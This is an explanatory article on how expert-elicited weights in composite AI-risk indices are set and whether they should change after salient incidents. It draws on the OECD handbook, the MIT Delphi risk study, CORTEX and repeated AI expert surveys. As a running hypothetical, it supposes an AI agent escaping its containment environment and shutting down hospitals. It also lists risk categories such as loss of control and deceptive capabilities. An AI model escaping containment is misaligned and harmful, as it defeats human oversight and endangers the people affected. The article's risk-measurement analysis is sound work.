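# Updating expert-elicited weights for AI risk indicators after salient incidents

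## What is an expert-elicited weight, and what can an incident change?

Governments, researchers and companies track many signs of AI risk, such as scores on tests of dangerous skills, counts of reported accidents, and judgments of how well a developer guards its systems. They often combine these signs into one figure or a ranking to compare countries or developers, or to follow risk over time. An expert-elicited weight is a number that a panel of specialists provides, usually only once, for how much one sign should count in the combined result.

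Suppose that, after the panel has set its weights, an AI agent escapes the environment meant to contain it, and the press covers little else for a week. If the experts would now answer differently, they may have learned something, or they may be reacting to the headlines. It is hard to tell which without knowing what the original weights meant. Most of the theory about what weights mean comes from outside AI, from statisticians who build indices of countries and decision analysts who help people choose among options. The AI indices below illustrate this theory but don't test it.

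### The parts of a score

An *indicator* is a measured or judged quantity that people take as a sign of risk, such as a benchmark score or an incident rate. Its *indicator value* is the current reading. Its *weight* is a number that sets how much it counts toward the *composite score*, the single figure produced by combining the values with the weights. *Elicitation* is any structured procedure for getting such numbers from experts.

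The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each $x$ is an indicator value rescaled to between 0 and 1, and each $w$ is a weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this weighted sum by far the most widespread linear method.

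A made-up index has three indicators, and higher values are worse. Misuse (people doing harm with AI) has weight 0.5 and value 0.4. Loss of control (AI systems acting outside human direction) has weight 0.3 and value 0.4. Systemic harm (damage spread across an economy or a society) has weight 0.2 and value 0.5. The weighted sum is S = 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.42.

Because the weights add to 1, one can rise only if another falls, whereas all the values can rise together in a bad year. Each thing the index scores has its own values, but the weights are the same for all of them. If the index ranks ten developers, an incident at one of them changes that developer's value, but a new weight changes all ten scores.

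Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, showed that the weights in a weighted sum act as exchange rates between indicators, not as measures of importance. If indicator $j$ falls by one unit, indicator $r$ has to rise by $w_j/w_r$ units to keep S unchanged. In the example, a fall of 0.03 in misuse cancels a rise of 0.05 in loss of control, because 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.3 × 0.05. The 0.5 on misuse therefore doesn't mean that misuse is the most important indicator, although most people would read it that way.

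Exchange rates depend on units. Munda and Nardo imagine an index in which a loss of one percentage point of protected species trades against 100 million euros of national income, so the ratio of the two weights is 100,000,000. If the index used income per person instead, the same trade might be 100 euros and the ratio 100, even though nobody had changed their mind about species or income. Rescaling all the indicators to a common range doesn't fix this, because the weights then depend on the range chosen. On their account, weights can express importance only if the index gives up the sum and ranks by pairwise majority, which uses the order of the values and ignores the size of the gaps. This is a real drawback for an index meant to register incidents, because a jump from 0.4 to 0.7 would count for nothing unless it changed the order.

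### How to ask for a weight

The simplest way to elicit weights is direct rating, in which an expert, or the author of the index, names a number for each indicator. Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, scored 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI, and assigned weights of 20% each to the policy environment and the readiness of the professions, and 15% to each of four other categories. Direct rating is quick and transparent, but people who rate importance directly tend to ignore an indicator's range, the gap between its best and worst outcomes. In theory, an indicator with a wider range should get more weight, other things equal. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, a 1995 paper, reports two experiments testing this rule, in which direct importance weights did not respond to the range.

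In the method the OECD calls budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, so giving more to one leaves less for the rest. The organisers then average the answers. The method suits up to 10 or 12 indicators; with more, the experts come under what the OECD calls serious cognitive stress and start to contradict themselves. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, an index that ranks countries on AI governance. For the first edition, the core team split 100 points among the index's main parts according to relevance for outcomes, relevance for policy, and data quality. Government frameworks and actions got 80% and non-state actors 20%. For the 2026 edition, the team adapted that logic to a new structure, giving 60% to AI policy, 10% to civil society and 30% to enabling conditions. If data quality feeds into a weight,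 an incident that leads to better reporting could raise the weight even if nobody thinks the danger has grown.

Pairwise comparison breaks the task into smaller questions. In the best-known version, the analytic hierarchy process, the expert compares two indicators at a time and states which matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. A matrix calculation turns the answers into weights. With $n$ indicators there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so three indicators need three questions and a list of 24 risks would need 276. Because the answers overlap, they can be checked for consistency. An expert who puts A far above B, B slightly above C and C slightly above A has given contradictory answers. An inconsistency ratio measures the degree of contradiction, and the usual rule of thumb accepts ratios below 0.1.

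In swing weighting, experts judge how much it matters to move each indicator from its worst level to its best, so the weights take account of each indicator's range. The UK government's guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, describes the steps. Participants give 100 to the indicator with the most significant swing and score the others against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. In the guide's example of a family buying a car, safety is important, but it should get a low weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, because it doesn't help the family choose between them. In the three-indicator index, if experts scored the swings in misuse, loss of control and systemic harm at 100, 60 and 40, the organisers would divide each score by the total of 200 to get weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

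Munda and Nardo argue for the stricter trade-off method, in which the expert adjusts one value until two cases seem equally good or bad and the analyst solves for the weights. They concede that it is hard work and that it assumes no uncertainty about the values, which rarely holds. Swing and trade-off are the better methods, but in the 1995 experiments the weights from both still changed less with the range than the theory requires.

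The choice of method can affect the weights considerably. The OECD weighted the same eight-indicator index of technological achievement in several ways. Dividing points among the indicators gave university education a weight of 0.18, while comparing them in pairs gave it 0.25. South Korea ranked fourth under one set of weights and second under the other. So a panel that divides points before an incident and compares pairs after it could show *drift*, meaning a change in its weights over time from whatever cause, even if no expert changed their view.

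### Importance, urgency and estimates of harm

Even when the method stays the same, experts may answer a different question from the one on the form. The OECD warns that the points experts assign in budget allocation may measure "the urgency or need for political intervention" rather than importance. It gives the example of an expert who feels that governments haven't done enough about ozone emissions and so gives them more weight.

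The difference between importance and urgency is easy to miss until an incident, which can change one without the other. If an expert considers two risks equally grave but only one has a working regulator, a weight for importance would be the same for both, while a weight for urgency would be higher for the neglected one. An incident that exposed the neglect would raise that risk's urgency. If the government then passed a competent law, the urgency would fall again, perhaps below where it started, though the harm at stake never changed. If a panel had been reporting urgency throughout, its weights would rise and fall, and a reader who took them for importance would conclude that the experts kept changing their minds about how grave the risk was.

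Urgency is a legitimate thing to measure. Rost justifies the two 20% weights partly on the ground that these categories most directly require action, and readers of that index know what the weights contain. According to the OECD, constant weights may suit a researcher tracking how a set of variables develops, but an index for setting priorities needs weights that change over time. The problem arises when a panel supplies one quantity and the publisher labels it as the other.

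Some weights are estimates of fact. An analyst may ask experts how severe or how probable each risk is and use the answers as weights. Which risks to put first is a different question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (an anonymous survey in several rounds, in which experts see the panel's answers and reasons and may revise their own), collected severity ratings and separately asked which three risks concerned the experts most. An incident may show that a severity estimate was wrong. A priority also depends on what people care about and what they think they can do, so an incident can give reasons to change it but can't refute it in the same way. If the weight is a severity and the value it multiplies is a probability, the weighted sum is a rough measure of expected harm. It's then fairly clear that a risk that now looks more likely should get a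 higher value, and one that now looks more harmful should get a higher weight. If the weight stands only for "importance", there is no way to tell which of the two an incident should change.

### What the incident moves

A *salient incident* is an event that gets wide attention, whatever its value as evidence. It can raise an indicator's value, either by adding a case to the count or by leading assessors to judge the danger to be greater. It can also lead the panel to change a weight. Finally, it can change who answers the survey, which readers can't detect from the published number. Suppose six experts on a panel of ten would give loss of control a weight of 0.2 and the other four would give it 0.45, so the average is 0.30. After an incident, the worried experts are keener to reply, and the next ten respondents include four who would give it 0.2 and six who would give it 0.45. The average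 rises to 0.35, although no expert has changed their view.

Organisers can produce the same effect through their choice of panel. The OECD advises them to recruit people who know the whole field an index covers rather than specialists in one indicator. For a biodiversity index, that means biodiversity experts rather than bird experts. Adding several containment specialists after an agent escapes is tempting, but it would go against this advice.

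Changes of value and changes of weight are easier to see, but the arithmetic goes wrong when both happen together. In the example, the assessors raise the loss-of-control value from 0.4 to 0.7 after the escape, and S goes from 0.42 to 0.51. The panel then meets again and raises the weight on loss of control from 0.3 to 0.45. The other two weights shrink in proportion, to about 0.39 and 0.16.

| | Loss-of-control value | Loss-of-control weight | S |
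|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| New value only | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| New value and new weight | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The new value accounts for 0.09 of the 0.13 rise in S. With the old values, the new weight would have lowered S slightly, to 0.416, because loss of control was then slightly below the average of the other two indicators. Nearly all of the remaining 0.04 comes from multiplying a larger weight by a larger value.

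Whether that is double counting depends on why the panel raised the weight. It is if the experts reasoned that the escape shows loss of control to be more likely than they had thought, because the higher loss-of-control value already reflects that information. The error also continues long after the original incident has dropped out of the count, since with a weight of 0.45, every later rise of 0.1 in the loss-of-control value adds 0.045 to the score instead of 0.03, for every developer in the index.

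But one event can be evidence about both an indicator's value and its weight. Suppose the panel had assumed that an escape of this kind would embarrass a company for a week, and this one shut down hospitals. The value records that an escape happened. The discovery that each escape does more harm than expected is separate information, which in this index naturally belongs in the weight. The same applies if experts had marked an indicator down because they doubted that test results predicted behaviour outside the laboratory, and the incident then followed the pattern seen in the tests. In both cases the panel has learned something about how much the indicators should count relative to one another. How much to correct the weight depends on how surprising the event was. All this assumes that the value measures only frequency or likelihood. If the assessors already include severity in the value,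 raising the weight because of the hospital shutdowns counts that harm twice.

A weight may also need to rise because the indicator's scale has changed. Suppose a loss-of-control value of 1 used to stand for ten escapes a year, and the publisher changes it to stand for twenty. Every reading on that indicator halves, so its weight has to double relative to the others if an escape is to count for as much as before. The weights go from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to roughly 0.38, 0.46 and 0.15. The loss-of-control weight rises almost as much as it did with the alarmed panel, but only because the units changed. The publisher would also have to recompute the old scores, since figures from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

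The choice of indicators can also cause double counting. The OECD points out that if two indicators measure the same thing, that thing carries the sum of their weights. If an index has one indicator for reported escapes and another for experts' concern about control, a single escape may count in both. Correlated indicators can still measure different aspects of a problem, so someone has to check what each is meant to measure before treating the overlap as a mistake.

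Some events may be better kept out of the weights. Adeleke and colleagues compute a country's score first, then multiply it by 0.96 if the government deploys one AI system of a kind they class as an unacceptable risk. The factor falls to 0.9 for four or more. They do this so that the penalty stays visible, the other scores keep their meaning, and good results elsewhere can't fully cancel it. An index of AI risk could treat serious incidents similarly, with a factor that raises the score, provided the same incident hasn't already raised one of the values in the sum.

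## How are weights for AI risks set today, and how much do they matter?

Anyone who builds an index of AI risk today can survey a panel for the weights, choose them alone, or let the reader choose. The examples below come from the field of AI, so they are direct evidence of how people set these weights and how much the weights affect a ranking. None of them compares weights from before and after an incident, so they don't show how weights change in response to one.

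### What the MIT panel judged

MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The organisers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries from universities, companies, governments and civil society. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 (about one in five) completed the survey. The panel judged 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue goals that conflict with human goals.

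The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the answers and one another's written comments. A total of 214 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. The paper appeared in June 2026, seven months after the last round. Its figures therefore predate the widely reported AI incidents of mid-2026 and could serve as a baseline for a later survey. The organisers suggest tracking expert judgment over time, as the Forecasting Research Institute already does with its LEAP panel.

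For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Each level had thresholds in ten areas, from deaths to loss of privacy. Substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, for example, or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm meant up to a million deaths, or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or a comparable non-financial harm, such as the global collapse of democracy. In pilot tests, experts had found $10 billion too low a threshold for catastrophic harm, so the organisers raised it to $100 billion. They left the upper limit for severe harm at $10 billion, so losses between those two amounts fit neither level.

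Mean severity is the average level, with negligible counting as 1 and catastrophic as 5. An expert who put 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would have a mean of 3.7. The experts answered for two scenarios, both running to 2030. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five most severe risks under business as usual:

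| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (AI systems able to deceive, design weapons and so on) | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race that rewards unsafe releases) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (people attacking others with AI) | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
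| False information (errors that AI systems spread inadvertently) | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The organisers computed the intervals by bootstrapping, drawing many samples from the experts' answers and recalculating the average each time. The intervals therefore show how much a figure depends on who was on the panel, but not how wrong the whole panel might be. The intervals in the table all overlap with one another, so the order of these five risks is uncertain.

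The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points, and five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality (11%), and power centralisation (11%). The probability for competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. Anyone using this panel's estimates to weight an index would have to choose a scenario, and competitive dynamics would get much less weight under pragmatic mitigations than under business as usual.

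The experts chose their top three concerns from all 24 risks, including those outside their own field. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, in which people no longer share a common set of facts, tied at 21.6%.

### From answers to weights

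The experts supplied severity distributions and a list of concerns, but not index weights, so anyone who converts their answers into weights has to justify the method. Three risks have published figures for mean severity, probability of catastrophe and share of concern. Suppose an index contained only these three risks and, for each measure, its publisher divided each risk's figure by the total for all three, so that the weights added to 1.

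| Risk | Weight from mean severity | Weight from probability of catastrophe | Weight from share of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Power centralisation | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

Dangerous capabilities has the largest weight in the second column and the smallest in the third, although the same panel produced both. Switching columns after an incident would therefore make the weights drift, just as changing the elicitation method can.

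Mean severity is a poor source of weights because the severity levels are so unevenly spaced. Suppose experts are certain that one risk will cause severe harm, and give another a 75% chance of catastrophic harm and a 25% chance of negligible harm. Both have a mean severity of 4, but the second could be far worse in expected deaths, since a million deaths is the upper limit for severe harm and the lower limit for catastrophic harm. The mean also reflects likelihood, because an expert who thinks a risk will probably come to nothing puts more points on "negligible". Multiplying it by an indicator value that measures likelihood would therefore count likelihood twice.

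In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Comparing two risks therefore partly means comparing two groups of people. If one group is more pessimistic in general, its risk would get a larger weight for that reason alone.

### Why overreliance ranks both 8th and 20th

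Overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people trusting AI systems too much or becoming dependent on them, ranked 8th among the experts' concerns but 20th by severity. The organisers offer two possible reasons. Experts may name a risk outside their own field because it is salient and comes easily to mind, or they may care about things the severity scale doesn't fully capture.

The scale provides some support for the second reason. The definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, but neither appears among the ten areas of harm. An expert worried about lonely people confiding in chatbots could choose overreliance as a top concern, but would have struggled to assign it a level on the scale.

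The salience explanation is harder to judge because the two questions went to different people. The whole panel could name overreliance as a concern, but only the people who claimed expertise in it, about 111, rated its severity. The data are public, so someone could check whether non-specialists chose it more often than specialists did. If so, that would favour salience, since specialists would normally be expected to worry more. Until someone checks, the gap is a reason to suspect that publicity affects the list of concerns, but it doesn't measure the effect. If the concern question does pick up salience, a famous incident will shift its results in later surveys more than it shifts severity ratings, and an index weighted by concerns would move more than one weighted by severity.

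The gap in rank may also exaggerate the disagreement. The top five risks by severity differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and when scores are that close, a small change in the answers can move a risk several places.

### Weights from the designers, weights from the user

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, chose their weights without a panel. CORTEX is a method for scoring 29 groups of flaws in AI systems, such as leaks of personal data, and covers some of the same ground as the OWASP Top 10, a ranking of security flaws in AI applications. The score is a weighted sum:

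$$\text{Score} = 0.35\,U + 0.15\,C + 0.15\,G + 0.10\,T + 0.10\,E + 0.15\,R$$

$U$ combines how often a flaw leads to incidents with how much harm it does. The other terms describe the setting's social sensitivity ($C$), required level of oversight ($G$), technical exposure ($T$), public reach ($E$) and remaining risk after safeguards ($R$). Muhammad and colleagues present the weights as a balanced default for public-facing systems that aren't critical to safety, and organisations may change them.

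A simulation tested the scores by drawing the inputs at random around their default values. The scores barely moved, with standard deviations between 0.011 and 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the weights stayed fixed throughout, and testing other sets of weights was left to future work, so the simulation can't show whether the weights matter.

The published inputs allow a rough check of how much the weights matter. In the main example, a general-purpose chatbot or summariser, the five setting terms are the same for all 29 groups of flaws and together add 0.4375 to every score. Changing the weights therefore can't change the order of the flaws, as long as $U$ keeps some weight, but it can change their labels. With the default weights, 14 of the 29 groups score at least 0.70, the threshold for the "High" tier. If all six terms had equal weight, only seven would. Hallucination would drop from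 0.705 to about 0.69 and become a "Moderate" risk, so a company that audits only its High risks would stop auditing it.

New incidents reach a CORTEX score through $U$ rather than through the weights. In the worked example,

$$U = 1 - e^{-3LI/25}$$

where $L$ is likelihood and $I$ is impact, both on scales that run up to 5. Muhammad and colleagues take $L$ from how a flaw's incident count ranks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They say the curve amplifies the worst combinations, but it actually flattens towards the top. For a flaw with an impact of 5, a rise in likelihood from 0 to 1 adds 0.158 to the final score, while a rise from 4 to 5 adds only 0.014. So a run of incidents involving a flaw that nobody had reported before would change its score a good deal, and the same run involving a familiar flaw would hardly register.

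Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, leave one weight to the user. Their dashboard, the Systemic Risk Index, scores 18 AI models on the four systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The scores come from 1,188 test items in 19 public benchmarks, and a higher score is safer. A slider sets how much a model's general capability counts:

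$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$$

Here $s$ is the model's safety score, $c$ its capability and $w$ the weight the user chooses. At $w = 0$ only behaviour in the safety tests counts, and at $w = 1$ only capability does, with more capable models scoring worse. For example, a capable, well-behaved model might have $s = 90$ and $c = 60$, and a weaker, less reliable one $s = 70$ and $c = 20$. The first leads by 90 to 70 at $w = 0$, but the second leads by about 75 to 60 at $w = 0.5$. People disagree about whether greater capability makes a well-behaved model riskier, and the slider lets users see how the ranking changes under either view.

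The slider doesn't let users weight the four risks against one another. The overall scores that Emmerson and colleagues display match a plain average of the four, with a weight of 0.25 on each. In their overview of providers, xAI scores 59.6 and Z.ai 59.3, but if loss of control counted twice as much as each of the other three risks, Z.ai would lead by 60.4 to 59.7. A publisher who made that change after a loss-of-control incident would reverse the two companies' order even if neither was involved in the incident.

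Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard freely and then rate 13 statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 for understanding what the score means, 16 for understanding the effect of the weights, 14 for understanding the weights themselves, and only 10 for understanding what the score does not represent. The participants were a convenience sample of volunteers who rated their own understanding, and nobody tested whether they were right. Still, about a third did not report a good understanding of the weights just after using them, which is a reason to doubt that readers would know how to interpret a revised set.

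### How far a ranking depends on its weights

In a weighted sum, the gap between two things that an index compares, A and B, is

$$S_A - S_B = w_1(a_1-b_1) + w_2(a_2-b_2) + \dots + w_n(a_n-b_n)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are their indicator values. If A is ahead on every indicator, no choice of weights can put B in front. Weights decide the order only when each is ahead on something, and they matter most when the leads are large and point in opposite directions.

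The best published test in AI of how much weights matter comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI. The index scores 135 countries rather than risks, so it can show how sensitive an AI index is to its weights but not how sensitive a ranking of risks would be. Its three main parts are AI policy, civil society and enabling conditions, weighted 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose country A scores 70, 20 and 50 on these parts, and country B scores 50, 70 and 55. Country A leads by 59 to 53.5 with the index's weights, but country B leads by about 58 to 47 with equal weights.

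Adeleke and colleagues report an audit that recomputed the ranking in 47 ways. The auditors varied how they rescaled the indicators, how they combined them, and whether they used the index's own weights, equal weights or random weights within a set range. For the published intervals, they kept the 15 versions closest to the index's own method and dropped each country's highest and lowest rank. Norway's remaining ranks were all first place. Ukraine ranks 44th, with an interval from 26th to 49th, and South Africa ranks 77th, with an interval from 48th to 79th. Across the 15 versions, ranks were stable at the top and bottom of the table but not in the middle, and about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places.

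The intervals combine the effects of rescaling and weighting, but the auditors found that weighting mattered more, and that equal weights had a larger effect than random ones. But going from weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 to three equal shares is a drastic change. A panel that reconsidered its weights after one incident would probably change them less, so the intervals may well overstate how much an incident could change a ranking through the weights alone.

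Single indicators mattered much less than the three main parts. When the auditors left out one indicator at a time, removing the share of low-carbon energy had the largest effect, and it moved countries by a combined 34 places, or about a quarter of a place each on average. In an index with 38 indicators, then, changing the weight of one indicator after an incident may make little difference, while changing the weight of a whole part could reorder the middle of the table.

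Some other choices had larger effects than the weights. The ranking changed most when the auditors replaced the ordinary average of the three parts with a geometric one, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a very low score in any part lowers the result more. Emmerson and colleagues found a similar effect when they counted only a model's worst response to each test item instead of its average response. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, dropped from 72 to 36. A publisher who changes both the weights and the way scores are combined after an incident should report the two effects separately, or readers may attribute to the experts' weights a change caused by the new formula.

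Statistics don't determine what the weights should be, either. The audit found that the fairness indicator was somewhat redundant, so it could have had less weight and environmental impact could have had more. The index team kept equal weights because they are simpler and easier to explain.

### Are the numbers reliable enough to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject putting probabilities on an AI catastrophe. In their 2024 essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*, they argue that nobody has a validated method for producing such figures. There is no set of past AI catastrophes to count, as insurers count car accidents, and no tested theory to calculate from, as there is for an asteroid's path. That leaves judgment, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't prove skill at predicting very rare events. If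 one forecaster puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 0.01%, most likely no disaster will happen, and nobody will learn which estimate was closer.

Their objection concerns human extinction, and the MIT panel's bar for catastrophe is much lower. Some of the panel's 24 risks also have a historical record. Cybercrime, for example, already causes losses that people can estimate. Others, such as AI systems with goals of their own or the centralisation of power, have no such record, so the objection applies to them almost fully. Panels can make the task easier by asking about separate steps in a chain of events, as the non-profit SaferAI does in its risk models, but a step that has never occurred is still hard to estimate.

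The MIT study surveyed specialists rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and it acknowledges that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters. One used a threshold of 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the MIT study. It isn't possible to tell how much of the gap comes from the different definitions of disaster and how much from the different forecasters.

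The survey's organisers reply that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". This is fair, because a survey can accurately record what 272 specialists thought in late 2025 even if they were all mistaken, and an index can use that record if it is labelled as expert belief. But the organisers also argue that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, which is relevant only if the real probability is roughly 10%. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same mistake in a headline, where 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of 10% or more, although the text below attributes the figure to the experts.

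The objection applies less to weights than to probabilities, because only the relative sizes of weights matter. If the panel overstated every probability threefold, weights computed from those probabilities would be the same. But the errors are unlikely to be uniform. The organisers point out that the thresholds may be easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change, which could raise the figures for weapons and cyberattacks relative to those for inequality. A dramatic cyberattack would make that harm easier still to picture, and could widen the gap between cyberattacks and inequality even if the experts learned nothing new about either risk.

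## How can a real shift in expert judgment be told from noise?

Suppose a panel puts the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5%. An AI agent then escapes its test environment, and a second survey gives 26%. The 4.5-point rise can have four sources:

$$\text{observed change} = \text{opinion} + \text{membership} + \text{wording} + \text{random variation}$$

If the weights elicited before and after an incident differ, some experts may have changed their minds. But the difference may also be because different people answered, or because the organisers altered the question or the formula that combines the answers. People who are unsure of a number also rarely give exactly the same one twice.

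This split is simple arithmetic and applies in any field, but evidence on how large each part is remains patchy. Studies that elicited weights twice come mostly from water planning, and the repeated surveys of AI researchers collected forecasts, not weights.

### Separating the four parts

Organisers can isolate the effect of changes in panel membership by asking the same people again and comparing each person's answers. Suppose half the experts in the example return, and their average rises from 20% before the escape to 22% after it. The half who left had averaged 23%, and the newcomers who replace them average 30%. The returning experts then account for 1 point of the 4.5-point rise, and turnover accounts for 3.5. Even the 3.5 may include some changed opinions, because nobody knows what the newcomers would have answered before the escape.

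Keeping the questions, the answer format and the formula identical removes the effect of wording, except that a question that names a date changes as the date gets closer. The MIT panel judged harm up to 2030, so experts who filled in the same form a year later would be judging four years instead of five. If they thought the risk was the same every year, their 21.5% estimate should fall to about 17.6% without any change in their opinion of the danger. Asking about "the next five years" avoids that problem, but the five years then cover a later generation of AI systems.

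Repeating a survey when nothing relevant has happened gives an estimate of random variation. A panel with frequent surveys has more chances to do this, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes one that runs monthly. The rounds of a Delphi study can't serve this purpose, because the reasons experts exchange between rounds are meant to change minds. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the organisers also filled in each expert's earlier answers in advance, so anyone who clicked through a later round would look perfectly consistent.

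Comparison questions help separate a reaction to the incident from a general change of mood. After an agent escapes, organisers could ask experts again about environmental harm from AI, since the escape shouldn't change their judgment of it. If the returning experts' figure for dangerous capabilities rose by 2 points and their figure for environmental harm rose by 1, only 1 point of the rise in dangerous capabilities would seem specific to the escape. This assumes that a gloomier mood raises both figures equally.

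The weights make poor comparison questions because raising the weight on loss of control lowers the others, even if the experts' views of those risks haven't changed. The comparison needs a separate rating that doesn't have to change when the weight on loss of control does.

### People who gave their weights twice

Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, repeatedly elicited weights from stakeholder groups for a decision about Swiss water infrastructure. They used swing weighting and a variant called SMART/SWING. The weights changed over time with both methods, but less with swing weighting, which participants found slightly harder. The two methods also produced significantly different weights.

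The conclusions varied less than the weights. In every procedure, environmental protection and well-functioning systems got more weight than cost reduction. One unconventional option, a decentralised system, ranked first or second out of six in 92% of the procedures. An index publisher who finds that weights have drifted should therefore check whether the ranking has changed too. But the participants were stakeholders weighing goals for a local decision, so the amount of drift may be different for experts judging AI risks.

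Some studies keep the same participants but change the elicitation method. Zheng and Lienert (2018), in *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, interviewed the same ten people twice, using swing weighting and a method that works backwards from people's preferences among whole options. This design is suitable for comparing methods, but a difference between the two interviews could come from the method or from the passage of time. The method may well have the larger influence. Sayles, Smith and Jeffrey (2020), in *Customer priorities for water and wastewater services*, compared three ways of eliciting priorities and found little variation within each method but significant variation between some methods.

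In pairwise comparison, the inconsistency ratio only catches contradictions within one set of answers, so it can't replace asking the expert twice. An expert's answers could be perfectly consistent in March and again in June, yet produce quite different weights.

Two readings of the weights also can't distinguish a lasting change from a temporary one. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, a study of how much people say they would pay to manage a coast, used three time periods and notes that studies with two generally find significant differences in preferences. A third reading some months after an incident would show whether the weights had stayed at their new level.

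### AI researchers asked again

The closest thing to a retest of AI experts is a repeated survey of their forecasts. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences estimated when the world would reach "high-level machine intelligence". This is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A little over three years later, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 again for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They received 84 replies and could match 49 to earlier answers.

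For those 49 people, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, even a 14-year shift wasn't statistically significant. The result doesn't show that opinions were stable either, because a real change could easily go undetected in a panel this small.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a fresh sample, whose combined forecast was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 respondents. They take this as a sign of stability. However, the fresh sample was asked about an easier target, machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should be reached sooner, so the change in wording may have cancelled out a shift in opinion towards later forecasts, the direction in which the 49 returning researchers moved.

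The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. The 2058 figure comes from recalculating the 2016 answers with a new method, while the older method gives 2061.

### What the AI Impacts surveys can establish

AI Impacts, a research project, has repeated the 2016 survey three times, in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 results. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main figures from the 2024 survey. The last two columns show the year in which the combined answers put the chance at 50%. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply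 than people.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 (after exclusions) | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

These surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning each one drew a new sample. They can show that the average view in a profession has moved, but not that any particular researcher changed their mind.

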